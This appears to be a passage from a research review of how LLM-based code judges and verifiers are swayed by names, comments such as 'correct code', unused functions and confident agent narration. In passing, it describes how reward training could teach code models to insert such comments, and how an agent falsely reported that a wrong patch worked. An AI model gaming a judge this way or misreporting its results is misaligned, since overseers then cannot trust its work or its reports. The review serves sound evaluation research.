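All four metrics score a broken copy highest, then a working rewrite, then a solution to a different problem. The fuzzer had confirmed that the broken copies never gave the right output. CrystalBLEU had a reputation for separating equivalent from non-equivalent programs especially well, but its designers had tested it on solutions to different problems, where programs that behave differently also look different.

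CodeScore is relevant to trained verifiers because it learned from test results, and so could have learned to judge what code does rather than how it looks. In a sample of 854 pairs from its test data, Dristi and Dwyer found none that combined very high surface similarity with very low functional similarity. The training data probably had the same gap, so a model could do well on it by treating near copies as correct. Retraining CodeScore with some LoCaL pairs sharply reduced its error on other LoCaL pairs, which supports this explanation. CodeScore's correlation of 0.35 is much lower than CodeBERTScore's, so learning from test results may have helped somewhat. However, Dristi and Dwyer note that CodeScore's scores vary widely on unfamiliar code, and noise alone would lower the correlation.

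LoCaL deliberately excludes prompted judges because they compare code with a description instead of a reference. It shows that learned models can mistake resemblance to a reference for correctness, but it doesn't show how they behave without a reference.

### Changing only the names

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied names directly with a framework called Face/Off. It takes a piece of code and renames the functions, parameters and variables that the code itself defines. An automatic check confirms that nothing else in the syntax tree has changed. There are three kinds of renaming:

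- **Similar names:** each name gives way to one that CodeBERT, a pretrained code model, represents in a similar way.
- **Placeholders:** the names become `func0`, `var0`, `var1` and so on.
- **Misleading names:** the names come from an unrelated piece of code, called the donor.

In one of their examples, misleading names led GPT-3.5-turbo to write the wrong code. The model had to complete a function that computes the mean absolute deviation of a list of numbers, without a description of the task. The first line, which divides the sum of the list by its length, was already there. The model finished the function correctly with the original names and with placeholders. When the function was called `even_odd_count` and the mean was stored in `even_count`, it followed the names instead of the arithmetic and wrote code that counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference.

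The part of the study closest to code judging is a matching task, in which a model is given some code and a short description and classifies them as matching or not. The code comes from CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions from open-source projects with their documentation. Shen and colleagues used the same 600 samples for every kind of renaming, and tested each sample with its own description and with a randomly chosen wrong one. The table gives the percentage of right descriptions each model accepted, followed by the percentage of wrong ones it rejected.

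| Model | Original names | Similar names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 57 / 100 | 43 / 100 | 35 / 100 | 15 / 99 |
| Llama 3 70B | 88 / 100 | 84 / 100 | 75 / 100 | 59 / 82 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 81 / 100 | 73 / 100 | 71 / 100 | 47 / 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77 / 100 | 69 / 100 | 59 / 100 | 39 / 97 |

All four models accepted fewer correct descriptions when the names were uninformative, and fewer still when they were misleading, although the code's behavior never changed. GPT-4o-mini's false rejection rate rose from 23% to 61%. The paper gives two figures for GPT-3.5-turbo with placeholders, 35% in this table and 43% in another, but the overall pattern doesn't depend on which is right.

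The rejection figures are much less informative because a model can reject a random description without following the code, as with CodeScaler's off-topic programs. With the original names, all four models rejected every random description. The study included no nearly correct descriptions and no buggy code, so it can't show whether good names lead a judge to accept incorrect code, which is the error that matters most when someone uses a judge as a filter.

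Llama 3 is a partial exception, as it accepted 18% of the wrong descriptions when the identifier names were misleading. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that the donor's names can make a wrong description look plausible.

In a harder follow-up test, the model received the code with two descriptions, the code's own and the donor's, and had to choose between them.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
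|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 93% | 81% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99% | 99% | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 99% | 76% |

All the models except GPT-3.5-turbo chose just as well with placeholders as with the original names, so they could evidently work out roughly what the code was for without the names. In the matching task, where GPT-4o-mini saw code with placeholders and a single description, it accepted only 59% of the correct descriptions, yet it almost always picked the correct one when given two. Part of the drop in acceptance therefore probably came from a tendency to reject odd-looking code rather than an inability to read it.

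The misleading names, by contrast, moved the answers towards the donor's description, which caution alone would not do. GPT-3.5-turbo did no better than guessing. The other three models were still right about three quarters of the time, so they were using both the code and the names, and sometimes followed the names when the two conflicted.

Even here, the meaning of the names may not have been responsible. The donor's names may share words with the donor's description, so a model that only matched words would be misled in the same way. Replacing names with similar ones should keep much of the meaning while changing the words. This lowered the acceptance of correct descriptions by 4 to 14 percentage points, so the exact wording may well matter. But CodeBERT's substitutes could also be vaguer or less apt than the originals, and Shen and colleagues didn't measure how many words each version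 shared with the description.

### Newer models and actual code judges

The four large models in these tests all date from 2024, and none reasons at length before answering. Results on later models are patchier, but they suggest that the weakness has shrunk but not disappeared.

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compared how people and language models understand deliberately obscured code. Misleading names confused both, and the models gave wrong answers with high confidence. Models trained to reason were less affected. *Aletheia* similarly found that the judges that reasoned at greatest length were the hardest to fool with misleading comments.

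*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, turn scrambled code back into readable code. Some of the names in the scrambled code were plausible but wrong, and the model kept them. This is limited evidence of shortcut learning, because a model can copy a bad name and still understand what the code does. The study also cites earlier work on models of CodeBERT's generation, in which misleading names hurt performance more than random strings did, in line with the Face/Off results.

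Only a few studies have changed the names in code that models were asked to judge for correctness. The follow-up to the CoderEval study included renamed variables among its harmless rewrites. Jiang and colleagues changed variable names in CodeJudgeBench, and all 26 models, including reasoning models, were sensitive to the change. Renaming a variable doesn't alter which answer is correct, so this sensitivity is good evidence that names affect verdicts on correctness.

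Like most renaming experiments, this one does not show which property of the names causes the effect. Length may be one such property, since *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that long random names raised judges' ratings of both correct and incorrect code. If only the loss of shared words mattered, random names should have lowered the ratings.

### Bugs that leave the names in place

The opposite experiment keeps the names and changes the behaviour. Fedrushkov, He and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic vs. Structural Signals*, did this on HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in several programming languages. They compared prompted judges, which read the task and the solution and gave a quality score, with a method that asks the model no question at all. This second method adds up how probable a language model finds each token of the code, given the task and the tokens before it:

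log P(c | s) = Σ log P(cₜ | s, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁)

Here s is the specification and cₜ is the t-th token of the candidate c.

The prompted judges did well on model-written solutions, particularly when the judges were large, but they failed to distinguish correct solutions from copies with a minimal change that broke them. The log-probability scores did worse on the model-written solutions but consistently separated the originals from the broken copies.

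The palindrome function helps explain the second result. Its correct and broken versions have the same tokens, and so the same probabilities, up to the altered operator. If the model assigns `==` a lower probability than `!=` there, the broken version will usually have the lower total log probability. Between two independently written programs, other differences outweigh this small one. A longer program has more log probabilities to add, all zero or negative, and an unusual style makes many tokens less probable.

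Memorization could also affect the scores. HumanEval's solutions have been public for years, and a model trained on them would assign a lower probability to any change from the original text. In that case, a broken copy would score low because it differs from the memorized solution, and the method would do worse on new problems.

The judges would fail in this way if they relied on shared words and names. Changing an operator leaves those in place, so the broken copy should score as well as the original. Failed solutions written by models vary more, and some of them probably look wrong on the surface. However, a judge that follows the code's logic but misses small errors would produce the same results. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the names as well as the operator. If a judge caught more of the bugs after the names were replaced with placeholders, it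 had probably been missing them because of the descriptive names.

Judges also do not always miss small bugs. The two GPT models that Crupi and colleagues retested caught most of them, though perhaps partly because they were more likely to reject edited code in general. The form of the verdict may also matter. Crupi and colleagues asked for a yes or a no, whereas Fedrushkov and colleagues asked for a score, and one wrong operator may barely lower the score of an otherwise good solution.

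### Overlap between specification and code

A judge that favors code sharing words with the specification should accept code more often as that overlap increases, even when correctness stays the same. No published study seems to have tested this on a judge that works without a reference. The closest evidence comes from code search, where a model searches a large collection for code that fits a description.

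Code search models use words shared between the description and the code, which is sensible for their purpose. *OCoR* (2020) describes a model designed around this overlap. For a request such as "get all the data in table A", the answer is `select * from A`, and the shared table name is a good clue. The model builds a grid that records how much each word of the description overlaps with each identifier in the code. It compares words letter by letter so that it can also recognise the variants that different programmers use.

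Code search gets worse when the query and the code share fewer words. *Approaching Code Search for Python as a Translation Retrieval Problem* (2024) reports a mean reciprocal rank of 0.76 on ordinary Python functions and 0.60 on a test set with less word overlap. This measure is 1 when the right code always comes first and 0.5 when it always comes second. In *CLARC* (2026), which covers C and C++, every model tested lost accuracy when neutral names replaced the original ones, and lost more with random names. Even the strongest models, such as Voyage-code-3, lost a lot of accuracy. In a search test by Shen and colleagues, OpenAI's text-embedding-3 scored 0.91 with the original names, 0.72 with placeholders and 0.47 with misleading names.

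These results may not apply to judges. A search model has to find the right code among pieces on many subjects, and shared words are a good guide to the subject. The candidates for one specification are all attempts at the same task, so nearly all of them will contain some of its vocabulary, and the difference in overlap between correct and incorrect ones may be small. Search models of this kind also turn the description and the code into vectors separately before comparing them. A code judge processes both texts together, so it can compare a particular requirement with a particular line.

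Each of the three main studies leaves a different part of the question open. LoCaL varies how much a candidate resembles a reference, but most code judges are not given a reference. Face/Off varies the names, but it tests matching against random wrong descriptions rather than judging functional correctness, and it changes shared words and meaning at the same time. The HumanEval-X comparison varies the code's behaviour but keeps overlap almost constant, so it can show that judges miss bugs but not that overlap is the reason.

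One simple, direct test would be to leave the code alone and reword the specification, so that "the average of the positive numbers" becomes "the mean of all entries above zero". A variable called `positive_numbers` then no longer repeats the specification, but the name is still as apt and the program as correct as before. Researchers could do this for both correct and incorrect candidates and compare the acceptance rates. A drop in both groups would suggest that the judge favors shared words in general. If false acceptances fell and the acceptance of correct code stayed the same, shared words had been leading the judge to accept buggy code. The reworded specification would have to be equally clear, which people could check beforehand, because a vaguer one could lower acceptance for reasons unrelated to word overlap.

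### When names are legitimate evidence

One defense of the judges is that names are often evidence, and a good reviewer would use them too. Much real code depends on functions defined elsewhere. If a candidate calls `validate_email(address)` and the judge can't see the function's body, the name is the best available guide to what it does.

The reply is strongest for library functions. Changing a call from one library function to another changes what the program does, so the name identifies behaviour that the judge may have learned in training, rather than serving as a surface cue. Judges sometimes use such names too little. Crupi and colleagues examined wrongly rejected functions and found cases in which the judge had objected to code it couldn't see, even though that code belonged to Java's standard library.

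In their main tests, Shen and colleagues left outside names alone because the snippet doesn't show what those names refer to. In a separate test, they added a line at the top that gave the outside function a new, uninformative name, then used only that name in the rest of the code, without changing how the program worked. Accuracy on the matching task fell by a further 2 to 4 percentage points compared with code that already had placeholders and a similar number of extra lines. The test may understate how much the models use the real name, since it still appeared once in the added line.

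Some local names also carry information that the rest of the code lacks. For example, if a specification asks for the speed given a distance and a time, a function that returns `distance / time` clearly fits. If the function returns `para0 / para1` instead, a reader can't be sure that the arguments are the right way round unless the specification gives their order. It is reasonable for a judge to be less confident in this version. Similarly, the documentation in CodeSearchNet often describes a function's purpose, which is harder to infer without meaningful names than its behaviour is. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found that removing names hurts a model's descriptions of a program's purpose far more than its predictions of what the program does. So at least some of the rejections in the Face/Off placeholder test were fair.

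Shen and colleagues tested whether variable names affect models' answers when the type is clear without them. They chose 317 variables whose type, such as a number or a list, follows from the surrounding code, and asked three models for the type, changing only the variable's name. GPT-4o-mini was right 82.6% of the time with the original name, 79.5% with a placeholder, and 84.9% with a name that suggested the wrong type. The accuracy of GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3.1 70B changed by at most 3 percentage points in either direction. None of the differences from the original names was statistically significant.

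These models can therefore ignore a bad name when the answer is easy to read off the code, so they don't always put words first. Code judges may still rely on names, because their task is often harder. A variable's type is often visible in a single line, such as one that assigns it an empty list, but functional correctness can depend on every line and on how a loop behaves at its last step. A model that uses names to fill in whatever it can't work out will use them when code is missing and also when code is present but hard to follow.

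The defence doesn't cover that second use. The contest solutions in CodeJudgeBench are complete programs, so the judges had all the information they needed to ignore variable names, which have no bearing on the output. Their accuracy still changed with the names. A careful human reviewer might have made the same mistake, since descriptive names help people find bugs and misleading ones hinder them. But the bias has a wider effect in a model used as a reward, because it applies to every program the model scores rather than to a single review.

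## Comments, claims of success and unused code

Comments are easier to classify than names, because a name may carry meaning that a reader needs, while the computer ignores comments when it runs a program. A judge may use a comment to follow the code, but it should check what the comment claims before accepting it. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon and colleagues tested whether judges do this.

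They used solutions that people had submitted to beginner-level programming contests. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they picked 200 problems, each with one correct solution and one that gave wrong answers. They left out solutions that crashed or ran too slowly, and deleted all existing comments. Then they made six changes, one at a time, none of which affects what the program does:

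- a comment at the top that reads "correct code"
- a comment that credits the code to an expert and usually vouches for the result
- a comment that credits the code to a beginner and warns of mistakes
- two or three comments, written by OpenAI's o4-mini, that misdescribe what the code does in words borrowed from the problem
- strings of 24 random letters in place of the names of variables and parameters
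- a function from an unrelated contest solution, which the program never calls

The six judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all from 2024, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, from early 2025. Each judge was given the task and one solution, reasoned step by step, and answered "correct" or "incorrect". The table shows results for four of the judges, averaged over the five languages. The number before each slash is the percentage of correct solutions the judge accepted, and the number after it is the percentage of incorrect solutions it accepted.

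| Change to the code | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 / 40 | 80 / 35 | 66 / 21 | 53 / 21 |
| "correct code" | 93 / 51 | 88 / 45 | 82 / 37 | 79 / 43 |
| Expert author | 88 / 43 | 81 / 35 | 64 / 20 | 51 / 20 |
| Beginner author | 81 / 34 | 77 / 31 | 54 / 14 | 51 / 20 |
| Wrong description | 62 / 23 | 64 / 25 | 48 / 15 | 25 / 10 |
| Random names | 86 / 45 | 83 / 42 | 71 / 31 | 53 / 23 |
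| One unused function | 82 / 39 | 83 / 37 | 66 / 23 | 50 / 23 |

The words "correct code" made every judge accept more code, both correct and incorrect. In C++, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate rose from 65.2% to 81.8% for correct solutions and from 20.7% to 36.5% for incorrect ones. Wrong descriptions had the opposite effect. In Java, they cut GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 86.5% to 59.8% for correct code and from 36.7% to 21.5% for incorrect code.

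Praise from a supposed expert had very little effect, which is odd because most of those comments also include a promise that the code is right. Perhaps the claim "correct code" works better because it contains the exact word the judge must give as its verdict. This is a guess, since Moon and colleagues did not test other wordings of the claim.

Moon and colleagues also report that larger models were not more robust. Wrong descriptions shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 percentage points on average and Llama 3.1 8B's by 11.7. This comparison doesn't show that larger models are easier to mislead, because the Llama model initially accepted only 21% of correct solutions, so that rate couldn't drop by more than 21 points. It fell to under 5%, a loss of more than three quarters, while GPT-4o lost a little over a quarter.

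### Random names and unused functions

Most of the judges became more lenient when the names were random, although GPT-4o did so only for incorrect code. To test whether length mattered, Moon and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the Python solutions with random names of 1 to 48 letters. It became slightly stricter with single-letter names but more lenient with names of two or more letters, and the leniency grew with length.

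They suggest that the model treats long names as a sign of sophistication. This could help explain why the placeholders in the Face/Off study, such as `var0`, made judges stricter, while names made of 24 random letters made most of these judges more lenient. The original names may matter too, because contest programmers often use very short names, and replacing them with random strings removes less meaning than it would in a well-documented library function.

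Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding several did. Adding eight lengthened the average correct Python solution from 327 to 1,938 characters. Gemini then accepted 89% of correct solutions, up from 80%, and 53% of incorrect ones, up from 37%. A human reviewer would probably think less of code with eight functions that are never called.

The analysis of CodeScaler's errors lacked this kind of test. However, this test concerns a different judge, and it doesn't isolate length completely because the added functions came from correct contest solutions and so also added competent-looking code. Adding the same amount of meaningless text would show whether length alone is enough.

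### A moved threshold or lost discrimination

A cue that raises acceptance of both correct and incorrect code may not affect how well the judge tells them apart. Suppose the judge gives each program an internal score and accepts any program above some threshold. If the comment "correct code" adds the same amount to every score, more programs of both kinds will pass, but the difference in scores between the two groups will stay the same. The comment would then only make the judge less strict.

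Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions of this kind, offers a way to check. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the groups is

d′ = z(share of correct code accepted) − z(share of incorrect code accepted)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of zero means that the judge can't tell the groups apart. Moving the threshold changes both shares but not d′. Applying the formula to the averages for the five languages gives:

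| Judge | No change | "correct code" | Wrong description | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.34 | 1.42 | 1.03 | 1.22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.80 |

The threshold explanation fits "correct code" well, since d′ doesn't fall for any of the four judges. It doesn't fit the wrong descriptions, which made all four clearly worse at separating correct from incorrect code. Random names also seem to have lowered d′ somewhat, but the changes are small and noise could account for part of them. The assumption of equal bell curves is an approximation, so small differences in this table mean little.

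Adding the comment "correct code" made GPT-4o, which was already lenient, more lenient in Java. The comment hardly affected its ability to tell correct code from incorrect code, with d′ falling only from 1.44 to 1.42. Balanced accuracy fell from 74.9% to 71.4%, which would have misleadingly suggested a loss of skill.

A shift in the judge's threshold is still a failure of invariance, and it is harmless only if every candidate carries the same comment. When a judge picks the best of several attempts, a comment on one of them gives that attempt an advantage. When the judge's score is the reward, training can teach the code-writing model to add the comment. The shift also affects filtering. If a tenth of the candidates are correct, Claude's average rates imply that about 26% of the code it accepts is correct. Adding the comment "correct code" to every candidate lowers that to about 20%. Someone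 who knew about the comments could compensate by requiring a higher score, but these judges answered only yes or no.

### When a comment is a fair reason to reject

A comment that misdescribes the code is a defect. It can mislead the next programmer, and a human reviewer would ask for a correction. It might also be evidence that the code behaves incorrectly, because a programmer who describes the wrong task may well have solved the wrong task. A comment warning that the author is a beginner is similar evidence, since beginners make more mistakes.

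But the judges' instructions weaken this defence. Moon and colleagues asked only whether the code correctly implements the task. One phrase in the prompt, that the code should "align logically with the task description", might have led a judge to consider comments, but the rest is about outputs and edge cases. The judges also had the whole program. A suspicious comment is a good reason to read the code more carefully, and careful reading should have led them to accept the correct solutions.

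In one of their examples, a group of people must travel through six cities by five means of transport, each with a limited capacity. The solution, only a few lines long, finds the smallest capacity, works out how many trips the group needs at that bottleneck, and adds the travel time. The judge explained this accurately and accepted the solution, but it rejected versions of the same code that added a wrong description, a beginner's comment or an unused function.

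In the case studies, the judge went wrong in different ways. When the code had a wrong description, the judge used the false claim to justify rejecting it. When incorrect code was labelled "correct code" or praised by an expert, the judge's reasoning was sound, but its verdict didn't follow from it. With random names, the reasoning was faulty. These are single examples, but they fit the d′ results, in which "correct code" did not lower d′ and wrong descriptions lowered it the most.

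### Asking the judge to write tests first

Moon and colleagues tried one remedy, again with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Python. The model first wrote at least three test cases from the task description alone. It then received the code and the tests, and reasoned through each test without running the code.

| Change to the code | Direct verdict | With written tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7 / 36.5 | 63.8 / 30.3 |
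| "correct code" | 88.1 / 48.2 | 71.9 / 37.0 |
| Wrong description | 68.8 / 23.5 | 60.5 / 26.8 |
| Random names | 84.3 / 48.2 | 69.5 / 37.7 |

(Percentage of correct solutions accepted, then of incorrect ones.)

Writing tests helped most against wrong descriptions, which lowered Gemini's acceptance of correct code by about 11 points when it judged directly and by about 3 when it wrote tests first. This is probably because the model wrote the tests before it was given the comments, so they couldn't change how it interpreted the task. The claim "Correct code" still raised acceptance of correct solutions by 8 points and of incorrect ones by 7. A model that predicts the output of each test without running the code can still be biased toward the expected output.

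The method also made the judge less accurate on unaltered code. The average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions fell from 71.6% to 66.75%, mostly because it rejected more correct solutions. Some of the expected outputs it wrote may have been wrong.

All of these judges are at least 18 months old, and none was trained to reason at length. The Aletheia results suggest that newer reasoning models may do better. The contest solutions have also been public for years, so a judge may have recognised some of them.

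### Notes that favour one of two answers

*Bias in the Loop* put the cues in the judge's instructions and added no comments to the code. The judge had to pick the better answer in each pair from CodeJudgeBench, and the prompt could include a note describing each answer. One note said that the first answer "communicates in a confident, constructive tone" and that the second was hesitant and somewhat negative. The study tested eleven such notes, and also swapped the order of the answers, on three tasks: writing code, repairing code and writing tests.

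Two small open models were tested with the answers in both orders: Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which specialises in code, and Qwen3-4B, a general model. The table gives their accuracy on the code-writing task, first when the correct answer is shown first and then when it is shown second. The notes always describe the answer shown first, whether or not it is correct.

| Description of the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Qwen3-4B |
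|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% / 44.3% | 67.5% / 75.4% |
| Confident tone | 92.6% / 8.4% | 76.4% / 66.9% |
| Refined revision of the second | 86.9% / 16.8% | 76.7% / 65.5% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78.1% / 23.9% | 71.7% / 71.7% |
| Long and highly detailed | 30.4% / 72.1% | 57.6% / 80.2% |

When the note described the first answer as confident, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose that answer about 92% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. Calling the first answer long and detailed pushed both models towards the second. Gemini, by contrast, became more lenient when programs really were longer.

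Averaged over the two orders, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B picked the correct answer 52.6% of the time without a note and 50.5% with the note about tone. Both rates are close to guessing, so there was almost no judgement for the note to override. Qwen3-4B was right about 71.5% of the time with or without that note. The note had changed its preference for the first answer, much as "correct code" had moved the threshold.

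The code-specialised model was much easier to influence, but this is weak evidence that specialising in code was the cause. It was the weaker judge from the start, and a judge that can't assess the code itself will follow any hint. The comparison is also uneven because the study excluded the many inputs on which Qwen3-4B gave no usable verdict, and the inputs it did answer may have been easier.

On the hardest code repairs, calling the first answer a refined revision raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 43% to 62% when that answer was correct, and lowered it from 55% to 37% when it wasn't. On easy repairs, the same description changed accuracy by only 2 or 3 points.

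The notes also made the weaker judge more consistent. Across two runs of each code-writing comparison, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same verdict 59% of the time without a note and 86% with the note about tone. Developers who check a judge by repeating comparisons could mistake this consistency for reliability.

In one example, the model's reasoning changed along with its verdict. The task was to find the smallest total change that turns every number in a list into the same palindrome (a number that reads the same in both directions). The first of the two answers was the correct one, and it tested only the 1,000 palindromes nearest the median. Without a note, Qwen3-4B wrote that this shortcut might miss the best palindrome, and it chose the slower second answer. With a note that the first answer came with step-by-step reasoning, the model chose the first answer, described its method as correct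 and efficient, and rejected the second mainly for being slow.

The study also reports results for an unspecified version of GPT, but only with the correct answer first. These figures need checking before anyone relies on them. All 33 changes in overall accuracy, across eleven notes and three tasks, match those for Qwen3-4B to two decimal places. On the code-writing task, for example, the note about the handbook added 4.18 points for both models. Two models tested separately would not match this closely, so the GPT figures are probably a mistake made in preparing the table. This also affects the drop to 62.51% on test writing. The study's introduction attributes that drop to a distraction, but the table lists it under a note that credits the first answer to a well-known model.

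Even the sound results in *Bias in the Loop* concern a slightly different weakness from the one Moon and colleagues studied. A model may have some reason to trust a note in its instructions, because the note appears to come from whoever assigned the task. It has much less reason to trust praise inside the code it is checking.

### Confident narration by software agents

Software agents produce much longer claims of success. An agent repairing a bug usually describes what it is doing and often ends by summarizing what it has achieved. To find out how much their R2E-Gym verifier depended on this narration, Jain and colleagues trained separate verifiers on different parts of the agent's log and had each pick the best of 26 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified.

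| What the verifier sees | Accuracy | Chosen patch passes |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full log | 71.82% | 42.8% |
| Patch and log without the agent's thoughts | 68.77% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.01% | 37.6% |

A single attempt by this agent passes 34.4% of the time, and at least one of the 26 attempts passes on 64.4% of the problems, so a verifier could add at most 30 points by choosing among them. The verifier given only the patch added about 3 points, and the one given everything added about 8.

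Jain and colleagues conclude that the verifier relies heavily on features of the log such as the agent's thoughts, although only the patch determines whether the bug is fixed. The selection results only partly support this. Removing the thoughts lowered selection performance by 1.4 points, and removing the rest of the log, which may contain real test results, lowered it by another 3.8. Most of the drop in accuracy, however, came from removing the thoughts.

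Some of these differences may be chance. With 500 problems, 1.4 points is 7 problems. By the usual statistical standard, that difference would be reliable only if the two verifiers' choices led to different results on fewer than about 13 problems, which is unlikely with 26 attempts to choose from. The 5.2-point gap between the full log and the patch alone is 26 problems, which would be reliable if the results differed on fewer than about 175. That is plausible, but Jain and colleagues don't report the number. They also trained only one verifier for each kind of input, and retraining a verifier could easily shift the result by a point or so.

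Retraining on different inputs shows how much useful information each part of the log contains, but not which parts the full verifier uses. A thought such as "the test still fails" is useful, and a verifier should take it into account. To test whether confident language affects a verifier's scores, researchers could rewrite the narration in a neutral tone, keep the patch, commands and output fixed, and compare the same trained verifier's scores on both versions.

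Jain and colleagues give one example in which an agent was repairing a function in the mathematics library SymPy that checks mappings between groups. The agent's patch was wrong, but it reported that it had reproduced the issue, implemented a fix, handled the edge cases and kept the code compatible with older versions. The verifier predicted YES. Jain and colleagues examined the verifier's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the model's calculation. The two passages with the highest average attention were the agent's list of claims and a summary that begins "Great! The fix works."

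High attention to a passage doesn't prove that the passage caused the verdict. The log also contained a better reason for a YES, because the agent had run the repaired function on two groups and the program had printed a success message for each. The verifier may have relied on the narration or on real tests that happened to miss the bug. Jain and colleagues combined the verifier with tests partly because of examples like this.

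### Patches that look like good engineering

Even with the narration removed, the style of the patch could still influence a judge. In *All that glitters*, Avraham describes a judge at AI21 Labs that strongly preferred small, clean and focused patches resembling the official fix, even to patches that worked but were less polished. The preference persisted on newer problems, chosen to avoid official fixes that the judge might have seen in training. This suggests that the judge was responding to the general look of such fixes.

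*The effort halo*, a post by Faros AI, which sells software for managing engineering teams, describes almost the opposite bias. The company's judge scored patches against a rubric and gave extra credit to those whose structure resembled a thorough engineer's work, mostly when the patches had failed. Faros AI argues that each model and each agent program has a characteristic style, so the extra credit consistently favors some of them and would distort a ranking of models.

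The two companies used different judges and instructions, so both reports could be accurate. They suggest that no single style scores best in every set-up and that a judge's style preference has to be measured in each one. Both are company posts about their own systems, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, and neither rules out that style was correlated with something else that affected the judge's scores.

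Both findings also rely on labels that can be wrong, because SWE-bench tests sometimes fail correct patches. Faros AI checked for patches that were nearly right but failed every test for a mechanical reason, such as a broken import. These made up about 1% of the high-scoring failures on SWE-bench Verified, and removing them made no real difference. That check wouldn't catch correct patches that fail because the tests are too strict. The problem is reversed for Avraham's judge, because METR's maintainers rejected some passing patches for their style or length. A judge that prefers small, clean patches may therefore agree with maintainers more often than with the tests, but it would still be wrong about functional correctness whenever it chose a tidy patch that fails over a clumsy one that works.

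## Judging errors with other causes

A judge that accepts a tidy patch that fails its tests may not have been influenced by the tidiness. It may have missed a bug or interpreted the task differently from whoever wrote the tests. The wrong verdict looks the same in each case, so on its own it isn't evidence of a shortcut. The causes differ in which change would correct the verdict. If the judge relied on a surface cue, removing the cue without changing the code's behavior should correct it. Errors with other causes should respond to different changes, such as revising the instructions or making the code easier to follow.

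### A tendency to find fault

*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) tested three judges on only correct code. The code came from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, which is a small set of classic algorithms with known bugs and their corrections. The shortest prompt required only a yes or no. Another also required an explanation, and the longest added a corrected version if the answer was no. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 47.6% of the HumanEval solutions with the shortest prompt, 78.0% when it had to explain, and 89.0% with the longest prompt. From the shortest prompt to the longest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 22.0% to 33.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 40.9% to 47.0%.

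A test with only correct code can't distinguish a strict judge from a poor one, and a judge that accepted everything would get a perfect score. The follow-up, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, therefore paired each correct solution with a buggy one. It also replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, and added two small open models. The table shows the percentage of correct HumanEval solutions rejected, followed by the percentage of buggy ones accepted.

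| Judge | Yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 2.4 | 58.5 / 0.0 | 73.2 / 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 2.4 | 34.1 / 1.2 | 36.0 / 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 8.5 | 23.2 / 7.3 | 34.1 / 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 17.1 | 86.6 / 6.7 | 84.1 / 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 / 6.7 | 31.1 / 14.6 | 48.8 / 4.9 |

All five judges rejected more correct code with the longest prompt than with the shortest, although adding only a request for an explanation had mixed effects. For the most part, false rejections replaced false acceptances. On MBPP, the longest prompt removed nearly all of GPT-4o's 19 false acceptances but added 267 false rejections.

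d′, which stays the same when only a judge's threshold moves, supports this reading for some of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's d′ on MBPP is about 1.3 with both the shortest and the longest prompt, and Gemini's d′ on HumanEval is about 2.0 with both. These judges became stricter without getting better or worse at telling correct code from buggy code. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the five, seems to have become both stricter and somewhat worse at telling them apart.

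These results don't show that reasoning harms judgement, because the longest prompt asks for the verdict first, and for an explanation and correction only after a "no". If the models kept to that order, the explanation came too late to affect the verdict. The request for an explanation and correction must have made them stricter, perhaps because it implies that there is something to correct. In their first study, Jin and Chen also tried two prompts that put the analysis before the verdict. In one, the judge lists the requirements and checks each of them, and in the other it describes what the code does and then compares that with the task. GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 47.6% to 28.0% with the first prompt and to 14.6% with the second. But that study contained no buggy code, so the judge may simply have become more lenient.

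The candidates were the same under every prompt, so their names, comments and length can't by themselves explain why the verdicts changed. A tendency to find fault should make a judge reject more code of all kinds when the instructions invite criticism. A surface cue should make its verdicts differ between two versions of the same program under any prompt. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving a judge original and renamed programs under both the short and the long prompt. Neither study did this, so surface cues may still account for some of the 26% that GPT-4o rejected with the shortest prompt.

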